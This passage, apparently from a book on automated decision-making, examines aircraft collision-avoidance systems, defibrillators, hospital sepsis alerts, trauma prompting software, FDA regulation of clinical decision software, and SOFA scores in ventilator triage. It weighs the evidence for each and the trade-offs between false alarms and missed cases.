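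There are good reasons for pilots to follow the machine. TCAS could update its estimate every second and had coordinated its orders to the two aircraft, while the controller could not see those orders. But TCAS also made the situation worse by continuing to order the Boeing down while the Tupolev was descending towards the same height. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that reversing the Boeing's order to a climb would have prevented the collision, but the software's rules did not allow a reversal in that situation. Its designers had relied on pilots obeying, and recorded radar data show that pilots do not always obey.

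### The new rule and the court cases

The BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller noticing the conflict too late and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvring against the TCAS order. It also blamed the Zurich centre's management for the night staffing, and the international rules on TCAS for being "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The crew had received TCAS training, but never in a simulator, because the available simulators lacked the equipment. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, so it would be unfair to call the crew disobedient for following the controller.

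Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to make pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The agency changed its procedures in November 2003. Once a crew reports that it is following a TCAS order, controllers must now stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others. Pilots can still refuse an order if obeying it would endanger the aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

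The software took longer to change. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which included better reversal rules, took nearly six years to develop and test, although it made few changes.

According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU criticised Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, more widely than any other party. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined.

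The controller, Peter Nielsen, had died in 2004, when Vitaly Kaloyev, an architect whose wife and two children had been aboard the Tupolev, killed him at his home. Kaloyev blamed the man closest to the deaths, while the court blamed people who had had months to arrange proper staffing and maintenance. The court's judgment fits the two conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control, much better.

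Civil courts spread liability even more widely. In 2006, a German court held Germany liable because the country had never validly transferred control of the airspace to the Swiss. Courts in Barcelona later ordered two companies behind the TCAS equipment, Honeywell and ACSS, to compensate victims' families.

### ACAS X and the price of a needless alarm

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, and changing one rule can have effects elsewhere that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its orders in a table that a computer calculated in advance. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

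For aircraft that manoeuvre vertically, each situation in the table combines five things: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous order, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For every situation, the table lists the expected cost of each possible order and of giving none. The calculation is:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here *s* is the present situation and *a* is an order, or no order. C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the order leads to a new situation *s′*, and V is the lowest expected cost from *s′* onwards. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond late and for other aircraft that change course. In flight, ACAS X estimates once a second how likely each situation is,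 weights the table's entries accordingly, and gives the order with the lowest expected cost.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and 50 for an order, ignoring any later change of order. Two aircraft have a 0.2% chance of a near-collision if the system gives no order, and 0.1% if one of them climbs. The average penalty is 20 points for giving no order and 60 for ordering a climb, so the system gives no order. A few seconds later, the chances are 3% and 0.4%. The average penalties are now 300 and 90, so the system orders a climb.

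If the designers had set the penalty for an order at 500 points, the climb's total penalty would be 540 and the pilots would hear nothing. One near-collision would then count as much as 20 needless orders, instead of 200 under the original penalty. Choosing the penalty involves the same value judgement that the hospital made when it chose an alarm threshold.

Penalising orders can also lead to odd behaviour. In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, the best action with less than five seconds left is to give no order. Katz and colleagues explain that when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision, an order adds a penalty and achieves nothing. Some pilots might still prefer a system that gave an order.

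### Who set the costs

In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe how their team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working for the Federal Aviation Administration, adjusted the penalties through nine versions in fifteen months. They repeatedly ran simulations, looked at the resulting orders and changed the penalties to try to match or beat TCAS on every measure, rather than starting from a view of how bad a collision is.

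The first version reversed its orders nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it switched between ordering a climb and ordering a descent ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, so that no reduction in risk could outweigh it.

According to Katz and colleagues, the balance between safety and disruption also had to suit regulators, a European air-traffic research programme, potential vendors and pilots' associations. The committees that write the standards include airlines, manufacturers and controllers' unions as well. Passengers have no representatives of their own on these committees and depend on the regulators. Their absence matters less because pilots die in collisions too. But needless alarms mainly bother pilots and controllers, so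 their ideal balance may differ from a passenger's.

Passengers have some interest in fewer alarms, because pilots who hear too many may stop trusting them. More than 80% of the TCAS alerts in American monitoring data came during normal operations. In simulations of real encounters, ACAS X cut alerts by at least half.

ACAS X was also safer than TCAS in simulations by Holland and colleagues. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would occur without any system, with aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, the results imply that about 36 would remain with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. These figures are weaker evidence than a record of real flights because they come from the system's own designers and assume that pilots respond in a standard way.

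The 15 near-collisions include about seven that ACAS X fails to prevent and eight that it causes. So more than half of the remaining risk falls on people who would have been safe without the system. Holland and colleagues write that analysts usually pay more attention to the near-collisions the system causes than to those it fails to prevent. The best defence of accepting the ones it causes is that nobody can tell beforehand who will be involved, and everyone who boards an aircraft is at much lower risk with the system than without it.

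### How a defibrillator judges a heart

In ventricular fibrillation, which causes some cardiac arrests, the heart's lower chambers quiver chaotically and pump no blood. An electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal beat return. In other arrests, the heart has no electrical activity, or has activity but produces no pulse. A shock does not help these patients, who need chest compressions and drugs. Without compressions, the chance of surviving fibrillation falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points for every minute the shock is delayed.

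An automated external defibrillator (AED) makes this distinction for people who cannot. The rescuer switches it on and sticks two pads to the patient's chest. A recorded voice tells everybody to stand clear, because touching the patient or pressing on the chest disturbs the electrical signal that the pads pick up from the heart. For several seconds the software measures features such as the rate, size and regularity of the signal's waves, then classifies the rhythm as treatable by a shock or not.

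With defibrillators too, someone has to decide which error is worse. Under the American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals, an AED should recognise more than 90% of clear cases of fibrillation and withhold a shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms. The goals therefore allow a higher rate of missed fibrillation than of needless shocks.

On most public AEDs, the rescuer must press a button to deliver the shock and so can withhold it. Fully automatic models give a warning and then deliver the shock themselves. Neither kind lets a bystander deliver a shock that the software has not advised, though some models for professionals have a manual mode. It seems right that bystanders who cannot read a heart rhythm can prevent a shock but not order one. They may notice that someone is touching the patient, but they have no grounds for deciding that the software has missed a fibrillation.

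The main test of AEDs in public places was the Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004. It covered 993 sites, such as shopping centres and apartment buildings, in 24 North American regions. Investigators randomly assigned each site to have volunteers trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) alone, or in both CPR and AED use. More than 19,000 volunteers took part. At the sites with AEDs, 30 of 128 people treated for cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital (23%), compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites (14%). The devices gave no inappropriate shocks.

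The random assignment makes this good evidence that the AEDs saved lives, but the numbers are small. Sites with AEDs had an estimated twice as many survivors, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 3.77 times as many. Only two of the survivors had collapsed in residential buildings, so the trial provides little evidence about homes. It compared using an AED with waiting for an ambulance crew to bring a defibrillator, not with having an expert who had one at hand.

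### Why people accept these orders

Both machines have a narrow task. TCAS chooses a vertical manoeuvre to avoid nearby aircraft but does not plan the flight, and an AED distinguishes between heart rhythms but does not diagnose what stopped the heart. A narrow task leaves some dangers uncovered. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS worked as intended, but it is designed not to give climb or descent orders near the ground, where they could cause other accidents.

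People also agree on what these machines are for. Everybody aboard both aircraft wants to avoid a collision, and almost everybody would want a patient in cardiac arrest to live. By contrast, the Aegis and Patriot weapon systems had to distinguish enemies from people nobody meant to kill, and a missile that protects one group may kill another.

Engineers and doctors can also test the results. The developers of ACAS X ran millions of simulated encounters and then flew the system across the United States for nine months, which exposed faults in its traffic alerts. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a record of every order they give, so regulators can look for patterns of error. Researchers can check whether an AED correctly identifies rhythms that cardiologists have classified, and then count how many patients survive. Researchers cannot make similar checks from the public findings on Patriot.

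A rule about whom to obey is especially valuable when one person's safety depends on what someone else does. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate from simulations that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews obey. A pilot who overrides TCAS on a hunch therefore also puts the other aircraft at risk, because its crew is relying on the two orders being opposite.

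But a clear rule is not enough to justify obeying a machine without checking. Such obedience is much easier to defend when a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm from Patriot could kill, whereas an unnecessary climb usually burns some extra fuel and adds to the controller's work. An AED that wrongly advises against a shock still leaves the rescuer free to continue compressions.

### The same device in expert hands

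Hospitals began putting AEDs on general wards in the hope of giving shocks sooner. Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Automated External Defibrillators and Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 11,695 patients at 204 American hospitals that had done so. Of the 4,515 patients on whom staff used an AED, 16.3% survived to leave hospital, compared with 19.3% of those treated without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, AED use was associated with a 15% lower rate of survival.

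The difference depended on the heart rhythm:

| Rhythm | Share of patients | Survived, AED used | Survived, no AED |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock could help | 18% | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| A shock could not help | 82% | 10.4% | 15.4% |

After adjustment, AED use made no difference to survival among patients whom a shock could help. Survival was lower among the others, for whom an AED could at best correctly advise against a shock. To get that advice, staff had to stop chest compressions while the software analysed the rhythm. Chan and colleagues suggested that these interruptions might explain the result. A doctor or nurse who can read the rhythm on a manual defibrillator needs a much shorter pause.

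The study was not randomised, so staff may have been more likely to use an AED when the patient was sicker or skilled help was further away. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared patients within the same hospital units, so differences between wards are a less likely explanation. They could not rule out differences in who was at the bedside. The study is strong evidence that AEDs did not generally benefit patients in these hospitals, and weaker evidence that AEDs harmed them.

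The machine may have been equally accurate in the shopping centre and on the ward, but the alternatives to using it were different. A bystander without an AED cannot give a shock, so even a slow analysis is an improvement. A hospital team may already have a defibrillator and someone who can read a heart rhythm faster than the software can.

The 2025 American and European resuscitation guidelines still tell bystanders to use an AED as soon as one is available and to follow its prompts. For hospitals, the European Resuscitation Council's 2015 guidelines recommended AEDs where the first people to respond cannot use a manual defibrillator and the resuscitation team would take several minutes to arrive. They preferred manual defibrillation wherever trained staff could provide it quickly. To apply that advice, a hospital has to know how long its team takes to reach each ward and who there can read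 a heart rhythm, including at night.

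## Hospital teams guided by software: sepsis warnings and trauma prompts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A hospital team usually has hours to treat it, compared with minutes for a cardiac arrest, but antibiotics and fluids work best early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality, and report about 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis a year in the United States. Sepsis is harder to recognise than a cardiac arrest because signs such as a fever or a fast pulse have many other causes, and staff on a busy ward can take hours to put them together.

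Software can monitor every patient at once, which no nurse can do, and hundreds of American hospitals now use it to look for sepsis. Most of its warnings are false, unlike those of a defibrillator.

### From the patient record to the antibiotic

The most widely used sepsis software comes from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, using details such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and nurses' assessments. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears, but the software only gives advice. A nurse or doctor has to notice the alert, examine the patient and decide whether an infection is plausible. The doctor may then order a blood culture, which can identify bacteria, and a test for lactate, which can show that organs are not working properly. If the doctor prescribes antibiotics,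 the pharmacy has to supply them and a nurse has to give them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. For about half of them, the record displayed a warning flag and the pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in this group and 3.0 hours in the other. Over 28 days, the first group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so alerting the pharmacist early may have mattered as much as the prediction.

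### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). With the threshold at 6 points, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%.

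About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, compared with one in 15 of all patients, so an alert carried some information. But staff seldom learned anything new from it. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics on time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after the doctor had the suspicion it was meant to prompt. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment from October 2026, reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The comment describes the first figure as the share of high-risk patients identified, but all three are more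 likely to be the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 50% is no better than chance.

The Michigan researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* collects studies of the same model at other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

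Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study. The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, a definition that one of the researchers called "imprecise" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The choice of definition affects the result. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits, they counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis.

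### TREWS

A team at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with nurses and intensive-care doctors. The system prompts a clinician to confirm its alert. The 285-bed hospital studied in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* replaced a simpler pop-up with TREWS. The pop-up had appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ damage.

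The main evidence for TREWS is a 2022 study that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Its analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that about 14.3% of patients died after a prompt confirmation and 17.6% after a late one or none. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved roughly one life for every 30 patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly.

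That is far from certain, because nobody decided at random whose alert would get a prompt answer. If a patient has a high fever and an infected wound, a nurse can confirm the alert in minutes, but the patient would probably have received antibiotics quickly anyway. Another patient has heart failure and kidney disease, which make sepsis harder to recognise. Confirmation takes six hours, and this patient is more likely to die whatever the staff do. Wards that answer alerts promptly may also have more nurses. The bias could run the other way too, if staff hurry to the patients who look worst. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences in the records, but the records may not include a nurse's impression of how ill a patient looks.

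The study also had no group of patients without TREWS. It compared patients whose alerts staff answered quickly with patients whose alerts they did not, so it is better evidence for responding quickly to alerts than for installing the system. It does not show that TREWS is better than the Epic model either, because the Michigan team measured how well alerts identified sepsis, while the TREWS study measured what happened to patients with sepsis after an alert.

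### Newer versions and newer trials

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital can train on data from its own past patients. By August 2025 this version was running in 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

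| Health system | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital therefore cannot safely copy another's threshold. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites, although all four use the same product.

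The 60% figure is also generous. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

Staff could see the alerts during this study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing anyone the scores. With a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 8.7 visits for each true one. Its AUROC was 0.89, but this fell to 0.75 when the researchers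 counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. The new model is clearly better than the old one, but some of its accuracy still depends on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

Neither study could show whether patients lived longer, and few others have tested this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies measured how using the software affected patients' care. One of the three, a trial in a Thai hospital, randomised groups of patients. The share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

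*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports on a related system, which hospitals in South Korea introduced in stages to predict cardiac arrest on general wards. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 9.82% of patients died under standard care and 6.66% with the software. This 32% relative drop shrank to 22% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Among patients with alerts, doctors stepped up antibiotics a few hours sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance, so it is unclear how the software saved lives, if it did.

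*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which mortality was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove a bias that the studies share. The randomised evidence supports the modest claim that alerts can get antibiotics to patients sooner. Alerts plausibly also save lives, but these studies do not prove it.

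### Thirty-five alerts for one case

As the table's last column shows, staff in Michigan would have to deal with 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. If each check took five minutes, an invented figure, finding one case would take 175 minutes, or almost three hours of a nurse's time. At MetroHealth, with 21 alerts per case, it would take an hour and three-quarters.

Many of these alerts are for the same patients, because the model rescores everyone every 15 minutes. If the nurse checks each flagged patient only once, Michigan's 13% means checking about eight patients, which takes 40 minutes, to find each case. Changing how often alerts repeat can therefore change the workload about fourfold with the same model. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were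 still false.

False alerts also teach staff from experience to ignore later ones. If one alert in 35 is true and each is independent of the last, there is a 56% chance that a nurse's first 20 alerts will all be false. Repeated alerts about the same patient make such a run even more likely. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model's failings.

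Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis, with one alert per patient, and staff respond to a random 13% of its alerts. Only about 8 in 100 patients with sepsis would then get attention because of the model. Experienced nurses probably choose better than at random, but the sensitivity measured on a computer still isn't the share of patients with sepsis who get attention on the ward because of an alert.

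The absence of an alert can also mislead staff. At the thresholds in the table, the software gives no warning for four in ten patients who develop sepsis. A nurse who relies on the alerts could overlook a patient without one, as Skitka's students overlooked unannounced events.

### Prompts for a whole trauma team

The Alfred Hospital in Melbourne built software that guides the whole trauma team as it treats a patient under severe time pressure, and tested it in a randomised trial between January 2006 and February 2008. A nurse enters information, and the program combines it with the patient's vital signs. According to AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, the program then picks prompts from more than 40 standard procedures and shows them on a large overhead monitor, whereas the large screens aboard the Vincennes had not shown the airliner's altitude.

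*Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support* (Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues, 2011) reports results for 1,171 severely injured adults. The trial assigned 435 to teams with prompts and 436 to teams without, and the other 300 formed a baseline group. Reviewers used video to count every departure from standard procedures in the first 30 minutes, when teams faced about 25 critical decisions, or one every 72 seconds.

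Teams made 2.53 errors per patient in the baseline group, 2.30 in the group treated without prompts during the trial, and 2.13 with prompts. The fairest comparison is between the last two groups, where prompts were associated with about 7% fewer errors, or one fewer for every six patients. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04), so it could still be due to chance. The share of resuscitations without any error rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, so nearly four in five still had at least one.

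The error measure favours the software, because errors were departures from the same kind of procedure it prompted. If a prompt was wrong for an unusual patient, a team that followed it would still have scored well. The patients' results are more persuasive. Those treated with prompts needed less blood and had fewer complications from treating shock and fewer cases of pneumonia from inhaled stomach contents. However, the teams knew when they had prompts and may have tried harder with them.

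According to Deakin University, every trauma bay at the Alfred uses the system, and major trauma centres in China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ireland have adopted it. The university quotes Mark Fitzgerald, who directs the hospital's trauma services and led the trial, as saying that errors of omission fell by 21%. The trial's count of all errors, a broader measure, fell by much less.

A newer system met more resistance. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (2026) describes 30 resuscitations in which software called TraumaFlow made 74 recommendations that influenced or contradicted what the doctors were doing. Teams neither followed nor discussed 47% of them. The most common omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, which ten patients may have needed and did not get. The evaluators judged 16% of the recommendations inappropriate,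 which could account for at most about a third of those the teams ignored.

### How the US regulator treats urgent software

A clinician who must decide in 72 seconds has little chance to ask why the software recommends something. This matters in American law, which exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device on the understanding that a professional will review the advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced a 2022 version. This guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law.

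Software for professionals is exempt only if it meets all four conditions in the text, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it, and does not direct the decision.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

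Under the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition. The FDA reasoned that high automation and time pressure make software more likely to replace a professional's judgement and may increase automation bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. TechTarget reported that the FDA also listed software that predicts sepsis as a device in that version.

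The 2026 guidance drops most of this language, but urgency still matters. The National Law Review notes that at least one passage still says time-critical software fails the third condition, and raises the possibility that the FDA left it in by mistake. An example elsewhere in the guidance suggests that it was not a mistake. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device and the FDA will oversee it. CITI Program, which trains research staff, reads the January guidance as also treating time-critical alarms for stroke and sepsis as devices.

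The fourth condition supports the same conclusion. A program can list every reason for its score, but if a nurse has no time to read the list, her review is as nominal as a ten-second veto. The Alfred's software would probably also fail the first condition if a company sold it in the United States, because it uses a stream of vital signs.

Regulating urgent software as a device moves some of the checking to people who have months for it, though it gives clinicians no extra time. This makes sense when nobody at the bedside can do the checking. But a regulator who examines a sepsis model before it goes on sale cannot know that one hospital will need a threshold of 14 and another 37, so each hospital still has to test the model on its own patients.

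### Thresholds, patients and ignored alerts

Using a standard statistical formula to set a threshold can obscure a value judgement. Dutta and colleagues obtained their threshold of 9 from Youden's index, which in its usual form gives equal weight to sensitivity and to the share of patients without sepsis who are left unflagged. Their hospitals had 33 visits without sepsis for every visit with it, so one percentage point of sensitivity represents 58 patients, while one point of the other measure represents about 1,930. In effect, using the formula means accepting up to 33 extra false alarms to catch one more case. A hospital might well agree to that trade-off, but it should know that it is making one when it adopts the threshold.

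False alarms mostly burden nurses, who answer them, and patients, who may get drugs they do not need. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* warn that early prediction with AI could increase the unnecessary use of antibiotics and similar drugs. Pilots' associations had a say in how often ACAS X would interrupt their members. Ward nurses have at least as good a claim to a say in how often sepsis warnings interrupt them, since they know how many checks they can do in a shift.

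Review boards let both of the 2026 Epic studies go ahead without patients' consent because the research posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the silent test, which could not affect anybody's treatment, but it does not settle what a hospital owes patients when the alerts are live. Asking for consent during an alert would work poorly because the patient may be confused and delay is dangerous. Hospitals also do not ask permission for each alarm on a heart monitor. A notice on admission that software will be scoring patients would be easy to provide, but few patients would read it. It seems more important to tell a patient afterwards if an alert led to a treatment, or if staff left one unanswered and harm followed.

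Patients might also want to know how well the hospital has tested the software. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both Epic versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on alerts from the first version for patient care. That version had done badly in several independent tests.

A team is not justified in ignoring an alert just because most alerts are false. In Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with about 2% of those it did not flag, so a flagged patient was about six times as likely to have it. When the alert was right, it typically came seven hours before the staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Checking a patient takes only a few minutes, so ignoring the first alert is hard to defend. It is reasonable, however, to ignore a fifth alert about a patient whom a nurse examined an hour ago and whose condition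 has not changed.

Nurses can check every alert only if they have a few minutes for each one. If the hospital sends 35 alerts per case to a ward that can check ten, even conscientious staff will leave most of them unanswered, and some of those will be true. Management can count the alerts and the nurses in advance, so the hospital has decided how many warnings will go unread. It can silence repeats, assign somebody to screen the alerts, raise the threshold and accept more misses, or switch the system off. Leaving the alerts on and blaming the nurse who missed the true one would make that nurse a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

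## Triage: scoring rules for ventilators and algorithms for mass casualties

Triage means deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Later tests can often show whether a sepsis alert was right, but a doctor could know every medical fact about two patients and still not know which of them should get the last ventilator. Somebody has to decide whether to favour the patient more likely to survive, the younger one or the one who arrived first, or whether to toss a coin, and any formula or program that makes the choice has that decision built into it.

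Each ventilator plan that American states and hospitals wrote for COVID-19 set the same public rules for every patient. A later research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to build algorithms that copy a particular medic's decisions.

### A score and a committee

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Most plans for a shortage relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used it. A European working group developed the score in 1994 to describe how ill patients with sepsis were. Doctors give 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, nerves and blood clotting), based on the worst readings from the past 24 hours, for a total of 0 to 24.

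A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh sorted patients into four bands. Those with fewer than 6 points came first and those with 12 or more came last. Patients also lost priority if they had another illness likely to kill them soon.

Under plans of this kind, a triage officer or committee made the choice instead of the treating doctor. They had no patients of their own in the queue, and they applied the score and told the treating team the result. A doctor is supposed to fight for her own patient and cannot fairly compare him with a stranger on another ward. A committee could look at the whole queue and apply the same rule to a patient whose family was pleading and to one who had no visitors. Planners also hoped to spare doctors from having to take a ventilator from their own patient to save somebody else.

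The drawback is that the committee knows little about each patient beyond a score. If the bedside doctor sees that the score is misleading, she has to persuade people who have never met the patient. A committee that must follow the bands decides little except ties, so whoever wrote the formula makes most of the choice.

### How well the score predicted death

Researchers have tested how well SOFA separates patients who die from those who survive, using the AUROC, the same measure as for the sepsis models. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites a study of patients about to go on a ventilator, in which the AUROC was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.63). *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality* reports 0.57 for the first score after admission to intensive care, among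 patients who all needed a machine to help them breathe.

The score did far better at Henry Ford Hospital. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.883 among 320 patients. Everyone with a score below 2 survived, and everyone above 11 died. The mix of patients probably explains much of the gap. Only 111 of the 320 went on a ventilator, so the test was mainly whether the score could separate moderately ill people from dying ones, which is easier. A triage committee chooses among people who all need a ventilator, so the two poor results are the relevant ones for its decisions.

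A weak triage score may save only a few more people than a lottery would. Suppose that 100 patients need ventilators and a hospital has 50. Half of the patients would survive with a ventilator, and nobody would survive without one. A lottery would save about 25 people. If the scores of survivors and non-survivors follow bell curves of equal width, giving the ventilators to the 50 patients with the lowest scores would save about 28 people when the AUROC is 0.59, and about 40 when it is 0.88. Three extra lives are worth having, but a family might reasonably ask why such a weak predictor should overrule a doctor or replace a lottery.

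The score predicts better when doctors measure it repeatedly. *Serial SOFA‐score trends* reports an AUROC of 0.77 for the average score over the whole stay in intensive care, but nobody has that average when the patient first needs a ventilator. The average could only help a committee decide later whether to take the ventilator away.

Better predictors than SOFA exist, but some have their own problems. A rival score called APACHE IVa uses 145 variables, but they are recorded at admission rather than when the patient needs a ventilator. *SOFA score performs worse than age* found that age, which is easy to record, predicted COVID-19 deaths better than SOFA did. But a plan that ranked patients by age would put old people last for being old, and the accuracy of its predictions would not settle whether that is fair.

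### Black patients and the score

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 95,549 patients in intensive care. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk, and crisis plans that relied on it would give them lower priority than their actual chances of survival warranted.

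In an example with invented figures, a Black patient has 9 points and a 34% risk of dying, while a White patient has 8 points and a 36% risk. The Pittsburgh plan places 8 points in a higher-priority band than 9, so the White patient gets the ventilator even though the Black patient is more likely to survive. This error is unfair and also undermines the plan's purpose of saving lives, so it cannot be defended as a trade-off for efficiency.

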